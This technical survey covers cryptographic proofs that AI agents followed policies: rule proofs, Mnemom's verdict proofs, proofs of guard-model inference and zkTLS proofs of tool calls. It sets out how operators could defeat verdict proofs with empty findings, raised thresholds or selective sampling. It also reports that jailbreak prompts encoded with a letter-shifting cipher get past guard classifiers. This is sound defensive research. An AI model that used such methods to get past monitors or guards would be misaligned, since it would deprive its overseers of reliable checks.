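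| Rate limit | At most five refunds an hour | A committed counter and the verifier's clock |
| Order of steps | Verify the customer before paying | A committed step number |
| Banned text | Never send out a card number | No part of the message matches a pattern |

Even very long allowlists are manageable, because doubling the length of a list adds only one level of hashing. *Poseidon* reports proving membership in a list of a billion entries in less than a second.

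Text patterns are less suited to this kind of proof. In *Enforcing Policy with a Circuit* (2026), the company OpenMatter describes a product that compiles four kinds of check for a zkVM, including banned patterns and approved destinations, but gives no measurements. It also promises that a compliant action can always produce a proof, so the firewall never blocks legitimate work. That is true only of work that complies with the policy as written. A filter for 16-digit card numbers would also stop a message that contains a 16-digit order number, and would miss a card number spelled out in words.

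Rules such as "be helpful" and "do not deceive" don't fit this approach. Whether a reply deceives a customer depends on how she will understand it, and no field of the request records that. The retailer could prove that it followed a narrower rule, such as that any refund amount quoted in the message must equal the amount in the payment request, but it should then claim only that the amounts match. The alternative is to have a model judge the reply, which raises separate problems about what a proof of its verdict would establish.

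*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined three benchmarks for specialised agents, such as one that handles airline bookings, and found that explicit checks could enforce 74% of the requirements. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the inputs to a tool call. One airline rule, for example, forbids the agent to help once the customer has flown any part of the trip.

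That share is probably higher than most firms would find in their own policies. Of 80 benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 85% contained no requirement precise enough to verify. Many relied on the agent following unstated common sense, and others required it to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Someone has to decide what such a policy means before it can be encoded in a circuit.

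### Systems and measurements

The best-known early design is Aegis. *The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) proposed compiling an agent's policy into a circuit for Halo2, a proof system that needs no secret set-up. In the paper's example, an agent's clearance and a piece of data's classification are each a number from 1 to 4. The circuit checks that both numbers are in range and that the clearance minus the classification isn't negative. With the method above, this would take about nine constraints.

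Adapala and Alugubelly reported a median proving time of 2.79 seconds for Aegis and no successful attack in 20,000 attempts. Both results come from a simulation that ran no circuit. The program drew proving times from a distribution whose median they had set to that value, based on published benchmarks, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the defence. Aegis is a useful description of the approach, but the 2.79 seconds shouldn't count as a measurement.

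The gateway in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* does run. In its test case, a trading agent must show that a client's order is within a $10 million cap without revealing the amount. The proof starts from a commitment of the form

C = vG + rH,

where v is the amount, r is a random number, and G and H are fixed points on an elliptic curve. Anyone who knows the cap can compute cap × G − C, which is a commitment to the cap minus the amount. The verifier does this subtraction itself, so the prover can't substitute a different result. It only has to prove that both committed numbers fit into 32 binary digits.

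On one ordinary processor core, one such 32-digit proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check, and is 608 bytes long. The cap needs two of them, so the whole rule should take about 12 milliseconds to prove and 2 to check. An order for $7.35 million passed. For an order of $12.5 million, the software, run as designed, produced no proof, and 2,000 random attempts to forge part of one all failed. The security rests on the mathematics, not on that test.

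The paper compares this time with zkLLM's 15 minutes, which is out of date. FlashProve takes nine seconds per request, but that is still nearly 800 times as long as proving that the rule was followed, and it runs on a much more expensive processor.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also built a working circuit, with 531 constraints. Generating a proof took 352 milliseconds and checking it took 309, but both times include starting the software from the command line, so they are poor measures of the proving and checking themselves. The circuit is also too small to implement the full design, which has it compute a SHA-256 hash of the agent's plan. That hash alone would take tens of thousands of constraints. If the hashing happens elsewhere, something else has to ensure that the circuit checked the same plan that the gateway approves.

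#### A full policy language in a zkVM

Industrial equipment is a harder case. A relay in an electrical substation may stay in service for decades and has little computing power, so operators put a gateway computer in front of it to control who can send it commands. Someone then has to maintain and patch a gateway at every site.

*Prezta* (Wei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gateway with a proof. An administrator writes the access policy in XACML, a standard language for such rules. A compiler turns the policy into a program for the RISC Zero zkVM, and the device stores the program's fingerprint. To send a command, a technician runs the program on her own computer. The program verifies her signed login token, evaluates the policy and produces a proof. The device checks the proof against the fingerprint and compares inputs such as the time and her network address with what it can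 observe itself.

An updated policy compiles in about two seconds, and the device then needs only a new signed fingerprint. The compiler handled 323 of 389 policies in a standard test suite, one of which lets a named doctor read or write a particular patient's medical record.

Proving took about 14 or 28 seconds on a server with 16 virtual processors. The times fall into two groups because RISC Zero pads the length of every run to a power of two. An empty program took 3.8 seconds, and checking the RSA signature on the login token took most of the remaining time. Without that check, 88.6% of the policies took about 7 seconds.

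These times came after a lot of optimisation. The heaviest policy first took 1,302 seconds. Built-in instructions for RSA and hashing, along with other changes to the signature check, cut that to 176 seconds. Wei and colleagues then converted the policy's text patterns into lookup tables in advance, which cut it to 27 seconds.

The device has much less to do. Checking takes 14 to 15.5 milliseconds, and the proof is 238 to 250 kilobytes, which a further proving step could reduce to 256 bytes. However, Wei and colleagues timed the checking on the same server. They expect it to be practical on weak devices, which is plausible, but a decades-old relay would take longer.

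Rule proofs are therefore not always cheap. If the server rents for an assumed 70 cents an hour, a 28-second proof costs about half a cent, not far below the three-quarters of a cent for a FlashProve proof. The access rule itself takes very little computing, and the cost comes from running a general-purpose machine and an RSA check inside a proof. A purpose-built circuit is worth building for a spending limit that an agent uses a million times a day. A zkVM makes more sense for long policies that change often and control a few important actions.

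### When a plain check is enough

If the verifier may see both the policy and the data, it can run the check itself and doesn't need a proof. This is true in Aegis's example, where the clearance and the classification are both public inputs and the verifier could subtract one from the other.

It also applies to most of the refund agent's work. The retailer owns the policy, the customer records and the code that releases payments, so a few lines of code before the payment call will stop a $250 refund as reliably as a proof would. Hong and colleagues tested similar checks that used no cryptography. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more, perhaps because they tried something else when an action was blocked.

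o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* comes from a company that builds proofs for agents, yet it says that most workflows don't need them. It recommends them when someone who doesn't trust the operator needs convincing, the inputs are sensitive, and agents delegate work to one another. Its example is an investor who wants to know whether a fund's trading agent kept to its position limits all quarter. The fund can't simply show its positions, because the investor also backs three of its competitors.

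Distrust and secrecy together seem enough to justify a proof, even without delegation. An insurer that covers the retailer's fraud losses might want evidence that every refund last year followed the policy. The retailer may not be free to hand over a year of customer records, and the insurer has no reason to accept the retailer's own log. The law can also be a reason to use a proof. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* points out that EU data-protection law limits personal data to what a purpose requires, and a risk check requires only confirmation that an order is under the cap.

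Sometimes the policy itself needs to stay secret. *Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts*, a draft for the Ethereum blockchain by Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, proposes proving that an action satisfies a policy without putting the policy on the chain, where everyone could read it. A company might want this for the spending rules on its expense cards.

A proof can also be useful when nothing is secret. Prezta relies on soundness and short proofs, and doesn't use zero knowledge. The device could in principle read the policy and the login token, but it is too weak to evaluate them, and the technician's computer isn't trusted to do so. The simpler alternative is a trusted server that evaluates the policy and signs the answer. The device can check a signature with very little computation, but the server has to be reachable whenever someone needs to operate the equipment, and anyone who breaks into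 the server can approve any request.

When a proof is used to keep data secret, the verifier shouldn't be free to choose the rule. Each answer reveals one bit, so an insurer that could pick its own limits might ask whether a refund was at most $100, then, depending on the answer, at most $50 or $150, and find the exact amount within eight questions. The gateway for trading agents accepts only rules that a governance team has signed, which prevents this as long as the team doesn't sign a series of limits. The gateway can't hide how often an agent requests checks, and a burst of requests reveals to an observer that the client is trading.

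## Rules applied to a model's judgement

Suppose the retailer also forbids its refund agent from misleading customers. Enforcing this rule requires reading each message, and when there are thousands of messages an hour, another language model usually does the reading.

Some systems split such a check into two steps. A judging model reads the text and writes structured findings, such as a list of concerns with a category and a severity for each. A fixed function, written in ordinary code, then turns the findings into a verdict. The retailer might rate severity from 1 to 3, multiply each rating by a weight of 5 for misleading statements or 1 for rudeness, and add up the results. It could block any message that scores 10 or more and send those scoring 4 to 9 to an employee. A message with a grossly misleading promise and a slightly rude remark would score 3 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 16, so the function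 would block it.

The function consists of a few multiplications, a sum and two comparisons, so a prover can handle it much like the $200 limit. But proving how the judging model arrived at "grossly misleading" requires an inference proof.

Models can also judge actions. In *ToolFence* (2026), a model receives each proposed tool call along with the user's request and decides whether the request calls for that exact action. A label on each argument shows whether it came from the user, a named tool's output or the agent's own model. If the judge is unsure, it must refuse. The design includes no proof that the judge ran, so an outsider has to trust the operator's claim that it did.

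*Agenra* (2026) makes the same distinction with formal proofs. Its core, written in Lean, checks every tool call against the state of the task and uses up an approval before the tool runs. Theorems cover these steps, but they take the approval as given and do not cover whether the reviewer judged well.

### Mnemom's verdict proofs

The clearest example of a zero-knowledge proof for a verdict comes from Mnemom, a company that monitors AI agents. Garden describes it in *The First Zero-Knowledge Proof of AI Safety Judgment*. Each agent has an Alignment Card, a file that lists its declared values and boundaries. Checking an agent takes four steps.

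1. An analysis model reads the agent's reasoning and its Alignment Card. It writes down the concerns it found, their categories and how severe they are.
2. A fixed function applies thresholds, category weights and rules for escalating severe cases. The verdict is "clear", "review needed" or "boundary violation".
3. Mnemom hashes the reasoning, the card, the declared values and the context window, and makes a further commitment to all of them together. It puts these into a certificate and signs the verdict.
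4. For selected verdicts, a program in the RISC Zero zkVM takes the findings, the hashes and the rule parameters as private inputs. It applies the function and produces a proof of the verdict.

A customer can check the proof in a web browser against a fingerprint of the program. Each verdict includes a hash of the previous one from the same session, and a hash tree covers all of an agent's verdicts, so later changes and deletions should be detectable. Garden concedes that Mnemom itself publishes the root of this tree, and that a compromised operator could publish a different one.

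Mnemom proves every verdict that reports a boundary violation and a random 10% of the other verdicts, at a stated cost of about $0.005 per proof. If an agent service produced a million verdicts a day and 1,000 reported violations, Mnemom would make about 101,000 proofs a day for about $505. Proving all the verdicts would cost $5,000 a day.

Garden gives two reasons for proving only the verdict function. Inference proofs were too expensive, and a proof that the analysis model ran correctly would not show that its findings were right. The verdict function is small, and customers want to know that Mnemom applied its rules honestly to whatever the model found. Garden admits that the model can miss a violation, misjudge its severity or report a problem that doesn't exist, and that the certificate would not reveal the error.

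### What a dishonest operator could still do

The proof stops an operator from reporting "clear" when the findings amount to a violation. But the zkVM program doesn't run the analysis model, so the proof doesn't show that the findings match the reasoning they are supposed to describe.

Sigma Prime's *SP1 and zkVMs*, a guide for security auditors, explains the weakness for a similar zkVM. An ordinary computer prepares the inputs and starts the proof, but the proof doesn't cover anything that computer does, so whoever controls it can supply any inputs. To hide a violation, the operator could give the program an empty list of findings and obtain a valid proof of "clear". The proof covers only what happens after the judging, although Garden says that Mnemom proves "the auditor's judgment".

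A verdict proof is more useful when someone other than the prover produces the findings. A separate company could run the analysis model and sign its findings, and the zkVM program could reject any that lacked a valid signature. Proving would probably take longer, since checking a signature took most of the proving time in Prezta, the access-control system for industrial equipment.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* has the same gap. Its small circuit compares an agent's output with the output of a second run, which either the agent or a trusted service can carry out. If the agent does it, the comparison alone doesn't show that the model ran again, because a dishonest agent could submit its first output twice.

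The rule parameters in Mnemom's design are another possible weak point. Garden lists them among the program's private inputs but not among the inputs that Mnemom hashes for the certificate. Unless the proof's public output fixes them in some other way, an operator could raise the threshold until every agent passed.

The sampling also gives less protection than it seems to. Mnemom proves every boundary violation, which protects an agent's owner from a verdict harsher than the findings support. The greater risk to customers is a violation that the operator reports as "clear", and Mnemom proves only a tenth of "clear" verdicts. A single altered verdict has a 90% chance of escaping the sample, though the chance that 22 would all escape is only about 10%. Mnemom picks the sample after the analysis is complete, so the analysis software has no information about which verdicts will be proved. But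 a dishonest operator who also controls the selection could leave the altered verdicts out. Customers would be safer if they chose the sample themselves after Mnemom had signed the verdicts.

Customers must also trust the zkVM. zkSecurity describes a testing campaign that reproduced a known soundness bug in RISC Zero and found seven bugs in three other zkVMs. A soundness bug may let a prover get a false verdict accepted. Customers therefore need to keep their verifiers up to date and reject proofs made for versions with known flaws.

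### The price of a verdict and the price of an inference

Garden says that a verdict proof is at least a million times cheaper than an inference proof, citing unattributed estimates of $1,000 to more than $10,000 per inference proof. At half a cent per verdict, a $1,000 inference proof costs 200,000 times as much, so the claim holds only towards the upper end of that range.

Even the lower estimate looks high for the provers of the time. zkLLM's 2024 proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took up to 15 minutes on an A100. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists that GPU at $1.35 an hour, so the proof would cost up to about 34 cents. noze cites a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one processor core. If a core rents for about 4.4 cents an hour, proving 1,000 tokens would cost less than $2.

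Making a separate proof for each token of a 500-token reply would, at zkLLM's speed, cost about $170 for the 13-billion-parameter model and roughly $1,000 for one with 80 billion parameters. A single-pass proof avoids this cost.

By late 2026, the cost of proving a short request had fallen to about 0.7 cents, based on FlashProve's speed and Mills's price of $2.73 an hour for an H100. The table compares this with the costs of other proofs. The estimate for the spending cap assumes the same 4.4 cents an hour for one virtual processor, and the estimate for the longer *Sable* proof assumes the same hourly price as for the shorter one.

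| Proof | Text covered | Cost | Compared with a Mnemom verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap, purpose-built proof | None | $0.00000015 | 1/34,000 |
| Mnemom verdict, zkVM | None | $0.005 | 1 |
| FlashProve, batch of 24 | 1,024 tokens | $0.007 | 1.4 times |
| *Sable*, no zero knowledge | 4,096 tokens | $0.064 | 13 times |
| *Sable*, no zero knowledge | 16,384 tokens | $0.28 | 55 times |

For a short text, an inference proof takes little more computation than a Mnemom verdict proof. A judging model will often have to read a longer text, because an agent's reasoning and its Alignment Card can easily exceed 1,024 tokens. Even at 16,384 tokens, the inference proof takes less than 100 times as much computation as the verdict proof.

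Inference proofs still cost far more than purpose-built proofs of simple rules. FlashProve's proof costs about 48,000 times as much as the spending-cap proof from *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*. A verdict proof also costs much more than the spending-cap proof, partly because a zkVM has a high fixed overhead, as Prezta's tests showed. A firm that issued millions of verdicts under stable weights and thresholds could save most of the half cent per verdict by building a circuit for them.

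Proving only the verdict function has advantages besides price. Mnemom can prove its own code whatever model it uses, but only someone who holds a model's weights can prove its inference, so a firm that rents a closed judging model would need the provider to make the inference proofs. A verdict proof also doesn't have to wait for a batch to fill, whereas FlashProve's cheapest proofs do.

### Proving the judging model

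A customer who worries that the operator might falsify a verdict has just as much reason to worry about falsified findings. An inference proof can't show that the findings are correct, as Garden points out, but it would show that the committed model produced them from the committed text, so the operator couldn't make them up. If an auditor had measured how often that model misses violations, the customer would also know that the operator hadn't replaced it with a worse one.

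This is easiest for small classifiers. Jolt Atlas, a prover from ICME Labs, accepts models in ONNX, a standard file format that the main machine-learning tools can export. Benno and colleagues tested it on a laptop, an Apple M3 MacBook Pro with 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Parameters | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | About 250,000 | 14 seconds | 0.517 seconds |
| GPT-2 | 125 million | About 38 seconds | Not reported |

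GPT-2 has about 500 times as many parameters but took less than three times as long, so fixed overhead probably accounts for much of a very small model's time. Of the 38 seconds, sumchecks took about 16, running the model and recording its intermediate values took 7.5, and commitments and their openings took most of the rest. Benno and colleagues don't give the text length for either model, so we can't use these times to predict how long a proof would take for a typical customer message.

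Jolt Atlas reportedly proved nanoGPT 17 times as fast as ezkl, an older prover that took 237 seconds, plus about 400 seconds to generate its keys. The ezkl times come from the ezkl project's own benchmark, so different hardware may explain part of the difference in proving time.

Jolt Atlas can hide both the model and the text. The prover sends commitments in place of its sumcheck messages, then combines the values that satisfy the verifier's equations with a random set that also satisfies them. The combined values pass the check without revealing the original ones. Hiding the weights matters for a guard model because a fraudster who had them could try thousands of wordings in private until one passed.

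Two of the design choices need care in a guard:

- The commitment scheme depends on a trusted setup, a one-time procedure that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.
- To keep its lookup tables small, Jolt Atlas divides the inputs to some activation functions by four and doesn't correct for this later. Benno and colleagues consider the resulting error acceptable for most tasks, but it could change a guard's answer on a borderline message. Auditors should therefore test the altered model that the prover actually runs.

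#### Larger guard models

The guard models that firms use for general text are bigger than GPT-2. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) puts Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, at around 12 billion parameters, about 96 times as many as GPT-2. If Jolt Atlas's proving time grew in proportion to model size, a proof would take about an hour. At 16 bits per weight, the model also wouldn't fit into that laptop's memory.

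A GPU prover would be a better match. FlashProve's test model uses about 16 billion parameters per token, so a 12-billion-parameter guard might need about seven seconds of H100 time for a 1,024-token message. That would cost about half a cent, the same as Mnemom's proof of the verdict function. The estimate assumes someone adapts the prover to the guard and has enough requests to fill each batch.

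Guards also avoid two of FlashProve's limitations. FlashProve's standard proof covers one token, and a guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" can do so in one token. The guard also doesn't need to choose tokens at random, since the operator wants the same message to get the same answer every time.

#### Making an action wait for the proof

*Agentic Trust*, a companion paper to Jolt Atlas about agents that buy and sell, comes closest to gating tool calls on a proved judge. According to Benno and colleagues, it uses proofs of automated-reasoning models as guardrails and reports accuracy above 99%. A complete gate for the refund agent would need the following steps.

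1. The gate hashes the exact message and refund request that it is about to release.
2. The prover shows that the committed guard model read a text with that hash and produced findings with a particular commitment.
3. A rule proof shows that the committed verdict function gives "clear" for those findings.
4. The gate checks both proofs, makes sure that the hashes and commitments match, and releases the refund.

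The first step prevents the operator from giving the guard a harmless message while sending a different one. The shared commitment to the findings prevents the operator from replacing them with an empty list between the model and the function, which Mnemom's design allows.

If the gate's owner has the guard's weights and may read the message, it can run the guard itself and skip the proofs. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses hardware attestation instead of zero-knowledge proofs to show that a developer ran the promised guardrail.

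#### When the judge is wrong

Even 99% accuracy leaves many errors when violations are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 refund requests is fraudulent, and a guard gives the right answer 99% of the time for both honest and fraudulent requests. Out of a million requests, it would stop 990 of the 1,000 fraudulent ones, but also 9,990 honest ones, which would make up 91% of all the requests it blocked. Such a guard is better suited to sending cases to an employee than to refusing refunds by itself.

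Accuracy can also fall sharply when people try to evade the guard. Ball and colleagues tested two older guards on 1,097 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. Encoding the prompts with a simple letter-shifting cipher raised those figures to 88% and 92%. An inference proof would have verified for each of these mistakes. Ball and colleagues also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient external filter can catch every harmful output from every model.

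An operator who publishes a commitment to a guard should therefore also publish how often the guard misses new attacks, including encoded ones, and repeat the test as attackers adapt.

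## Proving what a tool was asked and what it returned

To handle a refund, the agent reads the customer's record, looks up the order and asks a payment company to send $140. An outsider who later reviews the payment, such as the retailer's fraud insurer, may want evidence for four separate claims about these tool calls.

| Claim | In the refund | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The call was permitted | The amount is under the limit and the record lists the customer as verified | A rule proof |
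| The agent sent the call as recorded | The payment company received a request for $140 on this order | A proof about the connection, or the receiver's signature |
| The reply came from the named source | The payment company's server answered "accepted" | The same evidence, or a zkVM proof if the tool is a program |
| The reply is true | The customer really is who the record says, and the money reached her | Other records and human checks |

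A rule proof takes the amount and the customer's status as given, so it is worth little unless something else supports them.

### How zkTLS works

Agents reach most outside tools over TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web pages. At the start of a session, the server proves its identity with a digital signature. After that, the two sides protect their messages with shared keys, and each message carries a tag that only someone with the shared key can compute. The retailer can tell from the tag that a reply came from the payment company, because it knows it didn't write the reply itself. But Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) point out in *DECO* that the client holds the same key as the server and could have tagged any reply it liked, so a saved copy of the session doesn't prove to the insurer what the payment company sent.

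zkTLS solves this by withholding part of the key from the client until it can no longer change the reply. In DECO, with the retailer as prover and the insurer as verifier, a session runs as follows.

1. The payment company's server sends a signed public value, and the retailer and the insurer both check the signature. Each of them picks a secret number, and the retailer sends the server one public value that combines the two.
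2. The retailer and the insurer run a two-party computation, in which each supplies a secret input and neither sees the other's. Each ends up with a share of the authentication key, which the server holds whole.
3. They jointly compute the tag for the request, without showing the request to the insurer, and the retailer sends it to the server.
4. The retailer passes the server's encrypted reply to the insurer, which commits the retailer to it.
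5. The insurer hands over its share of the key, and the retailer checks the reply's tag.
6. The retailer reveals part of the reply, or proves a statement about it in zero knowledge.

The first step splits a secret between the retailer and the insurer, as an example with ordinary numbers shows. Suppose the public base is 10 and the secret numbers are 3 for the server, 4 for the retailer and 5 for the insurer. The server sends 3 × 10 = 30, and the retailer sends 4 × 10 + 5 × 10 = 90. The server then computes 3 × 90 = 270. The retailer can compute only 4 × 30 = 120 and the insurer only 5 × 30 = 150, which add up to 270. In the real protocol, the base is a point on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the server's secret number from the value it sends.

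The server runs standard TLS with what appears to be a single client, so the payment company doesn't have to change anything. Zhang and colleagues measured 2.85 seconds for the handshake and 2.52 seconds for the request over a wide-area network, plus 3 to 13 seconds for the zero-knowledge proofs in their test applications.

Revealing only part of a reply protects account numbers and passwords, but it also lets someone cheat by showing text out of context. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank customer who sends customer service a message containing the text "balance": $5000 and then views his messages in the same session. The bank's server returns his own words, and he reveals only that fragment, as if it were his balance. A retailer could do the same with the note field of a refund request. The proof therefore has to show both that the server sent the fragment and where it sits in the structure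 of the reply.

### What the verifier has to trust

If the insurer takes part in the joint computation itself, it has to trust only the cryptography and the server. The drawback is the amount of data sent. *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), from the open-source zkTLS project TLSNotary, puts the upload at about 30 megabytes before the handshake begins. That takes 52 seconds on a 5-megabit connection and about one second on a gigabit one.

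TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster version in which the insurer connects to the server, forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy that it can't read. After the session, the retailer proves in zero knowledge that its keys come from the handshake the insurer recorded and that they correctly decrypt the handshake's closing messages. The insurer also checks the server's tags on the data that followed. These checks tie the recorded traffic to one set of keys, so the retailer can't choose other keys that would decrypt it into a different reply.

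In a third version, a protected processor fetches the page and signs the result. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, consider this the only practical choice for large computations on private data. They also note that people call this version zkTLS even though it uses no zero-knowledge proofs.

| Version | Who connects to the server | What the insurer trusts, besides the server | Measured time |
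|---|---|---|---|
| Joint computation | The retailer | Cryptography | 3.6 seconds on fibre, 14.5 on cable |
| Proxy | The insurer | That nobody has redirected its connection to a fake server | 1.0 second on fibre, 1.6 on cable |
| Protected processor | The processor | Its manufacturer and whoever guards the machine | 1–20% longer than a direct call |

The times for the joint computation and the proxy come from TLSNotary and are for a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte reply. The processor's overhead comes from *VET Your Agent*, which measured calls to language models. A retailer's servers usually have fast connections, so the proxy would save the retailer only a few seconds per call. Some websites also block traffic from data centres, which can rule out a proxy run by the insurer.

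The insurer probably doesn't want to be online for every refund. A third party, called a notary, can take its place and sign a record of each session for the insurer to check later. With both the joint computation and the proxy, the insurer must then trust the notary not to collude with the retailer, since together they could fabricate a session.

*VET Your Agent* tested notarised calls between an agent and its model. A short call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds directly and 2.5 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation, the notarised call took 6.6 seconds, because the agent resends the whole conversation each time. The paper's demonstration trading agent used the notary for model calls, which carry secret prompts and passwords, and a protected processor for public market prices.

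They also list two problems that a better notary alone wouldn't solve. Their proofs don't guarantee freshness, so a retailer could present last month's record of a customer it has since suspended. The retailer can also run ten sessions and show only the one it likes. If the insurer supplied a nonce for each request and the server repeated it in the reply, the retailer couldn't reuse old sessions. Numbering the sessions at the notary would expose missing ones, provided the retailer has to use that notary.

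The TLSNotary software can't yet cover a server that accepts only TLS 1.3. Its proxy proofs use the key derivation of TLS 1.2, and the 2026 roadmap of PSE, the Ethereum group that develops it, lists support for TLS 1.3 as paused. DECO's design covers both versions.

### Tools that are programs

zkTLS shows which server sent an answer, but not how the server computed it. When the tool is a program, a zkVM can prove the computation itself. Suppose a customer bought three identical lamps for $420 and returns one. The agent calls a refund calculator, which divides 420 by 3 and returns $140. The zkVM proof shows that the program with a given fingerprint turned the inputs 420, 3 and 1 into 140. It doesn't matter who owns the server.

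The insurer can check such a small calculation by repeating the division. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* recommends replaying deterministic computations as one of its cross-checks. Even an empty program took 3.8 seconds to prove in the tests of Prezta, the access-control system for industrial equipment. A zkVM is worth using when the inputs are secret or when the computation is long and the verifier has little computing power.

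Databases meet both conditions. The retailer can't hand the insurer all its customer records, yet the insurer may want to know that a query ran correctly over them. *TruthTable* (Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) presents a prover built specifically for SQL, the standard query language, instead of running a database inside a zkVM. The retailer commits to the database and then proves each answer against the commitment. TruthTable supports 17 of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business questions. With a million rows, a proof takes 55 seconds on average to make and 32 milliseconds to check, and it is 24 kilobytes long. Proof of SQL, a commercial alternative, may be much faster. Its documentation, *proof-of-sql 0.123.5*, gives less than a second for analytic queries over a million rows, although the queries may be simpler than TruthTable's.

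Looking up one customer takes far less work, as the chain of 21 hashes in the refund circuit showed. But those hashes only prove that an entry exists. A query proof also shows that the answer leaves nothing out. Without that, the retailer could, for example, hide an earlier refund for the same order by omitting rows.

A zkVM can't fetch a web page, because the computer running it supplies all its inputs. A currency converter that needs today's exchange rate therefore requires a zkTLS proof of the rate it received and a zkVM proof of the conversion. *Binding Agent ID* combines the two by checking the zkTLS record inside the zkVM before the agent's program uses the reply. Each turn's proof also verifies the previous turn's proof, so the final proof covers the whole history, and no turn can be proved if the proof before it is invalid.

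### Tool replies in zkAgent

zkAgent's transcript proof shows that the model wrote its own tokens, but the tokens of a tool's reply come from outside the model. Wang and colleagues tie every such reply to a zkTLS or zkVM subproof and combine everything into a single proof. This protects users even when the program directing the agent runs on their own device, because the provider may host the tools as well as the model.

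In the refund transcript, the model writes a 40-token request to look up the order, and a 100-token reply follows. The combined proof must show that the subproof's request is the text of those 40 tokens and that its reply turns into those 100 tokens under the agreed tokeniser. Without the match on the request, a dishonest provider could look up a different customer's order and insert the genuine reply to that lookup. The combined proof must also show that the subproof belongs to this run, or the provider could reuse an old reply.

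A combined proof is only as strong as its weakest subproof. A zkVM subproof relies only on cryptography, assuming the software has no bugs. A zkTLS subproof that third parties can check later normally relies on a notary's signature as well, so a dishonest notary could get a false tool reply into an otherwise sound proof. The user should know which kind of subproof supports each tool reply.

### A gateway for proofs between agents

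*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (August 2026) describes an order-cap case in which one agent's tool reply comes from another agent's data. A risk agent asks an execution agent whether a client's order is under $10 million. The question goes through a gateway that contains no language model, so the gateway isn't vulnerable to prompt injection.

1. The gateway issues a context for the request, which includes a fresh nonce, the order's identifier, the version of the rule, the two agents' identities and the time.
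2. A small proving program next to the data fetches the amount, commits to it and proves that it is within the cap. The context goes into the hash that generates the proof's challenges, so the proof works only for this request.
3. The gateway looks up the rule in a registry, checks the governance team's signature on it and verifies the proof.
4. It adds the commitment, a hash of the proof and the result to a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one. The amount never enters the log.
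5. The risk agent receives the answer "allow" and a reference to the log entry.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for calling tools, and Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents, can both establish who is calling, but neither has a field for a proof about the data. The study adds that field to both. If a governed call arrives without the required proof, the gateway refuses it.

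The study timed two ways of proving that a number fits into a fixed number of binary digits. One is Bulletproofs, which was used for the 6.2-millisecond spending cap figure. The other is simpler and proves each digit separately. All times are for one ordinary processor core.

| Method | What it proves | Size | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | One 32-digit number | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
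| Bulletproofs | One 64-digit number | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Bulletproofs, combined | Sixteen 64-digit numbers | 928 bytes | 173 ms | 13.7 ms |
| Digit by digit | One 32-digit number | 28.3 kB | 749 ms | 766 ms |

Combining sixteen proofs saves space and about half the checking time, but it doesn't make proving faster. An agent that waits for every answer would do better with single proofs.

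Eleven adversarial experiments and nineteen checks of live exchanges over the two standards all gave the intended result. The gateway rejected proofs replayed for another order or an older version of the rule, and the registry refused rules without the right signature. Editing one log entry broke the chain of hashes. In a test of network isolation, connections to the prover failed with the restriction in place and succeeded after it was removed.

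### The source-integrity gap

Despite all these defences, a dishonest prover can cheat simply by committing to a false number. If the client's order is for $12.5 million, the prover can commit to $7.35 million, which is under the cap, so the proof is valid. Soundness doesn't help, because the statement is true of the number inside the commitment. The study calls this the source-integrity gap and describes it as a more serious limit on such systems than the time proofs take.

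The refund agent has the same gap, because the retailer could commit to the status "verified" when its database has "unverified". A query proof closes that gap if the insurer already holds a commitment to the real database, but it doesn't detect an entry that is itself wrong. Suppose a fraudster opened the account with a stolen passport, and an employee marked it as verified. The agent looks up the entry correctly, and the rule proof shows that a verified customer asked for less than $200. The retailer then pays the fraudster, even though every proof is valid.

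Allen and colleagues note that a zkTLS proof can show that a weather forecast came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. They add that a source's reputation is often a good guide to its data. Reputation is a reasonable basis for relying on an account balance from a large bank, but a weaker one for relying on a status that a busy shop employee entered two years ago.

### Connecting the proof to the facts

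The source can sign its data. The study's preferred design runs the prover next to the source system and has that system sign the commitment, so the agent never sees the value. Alternatively, the source can give the agent the value with a signature covering both the value and the commitment. According to the study, this can be done without changing the source system, but a database that doesn't yet sign its answers would have to start doing so.

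Signing takes almost no computing time, though checking a signature inside a zkVM can take much longer, as Prezta's tests showed. The larger difficulty is persuading each source to add the software and protect a signing key. Zhang and colleagues also object that a source which signs data gets to decide what its users may export. The signature helps only if the verifier trusts the signer. If the retailer signs its own customer database, the insurer has only a more durable record of the retailer's word. A signature from the identity-checking company that examined the passport would be stronger evidence.

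zkTLS avoids the need for the source's cooperation and costs a few seconds per call, plus the notary if there is one. It suits data held by someone other than the prover, such as a bank or a courier. It does little for the retailer's own database, since the retailer controls that server and can make it return anything.

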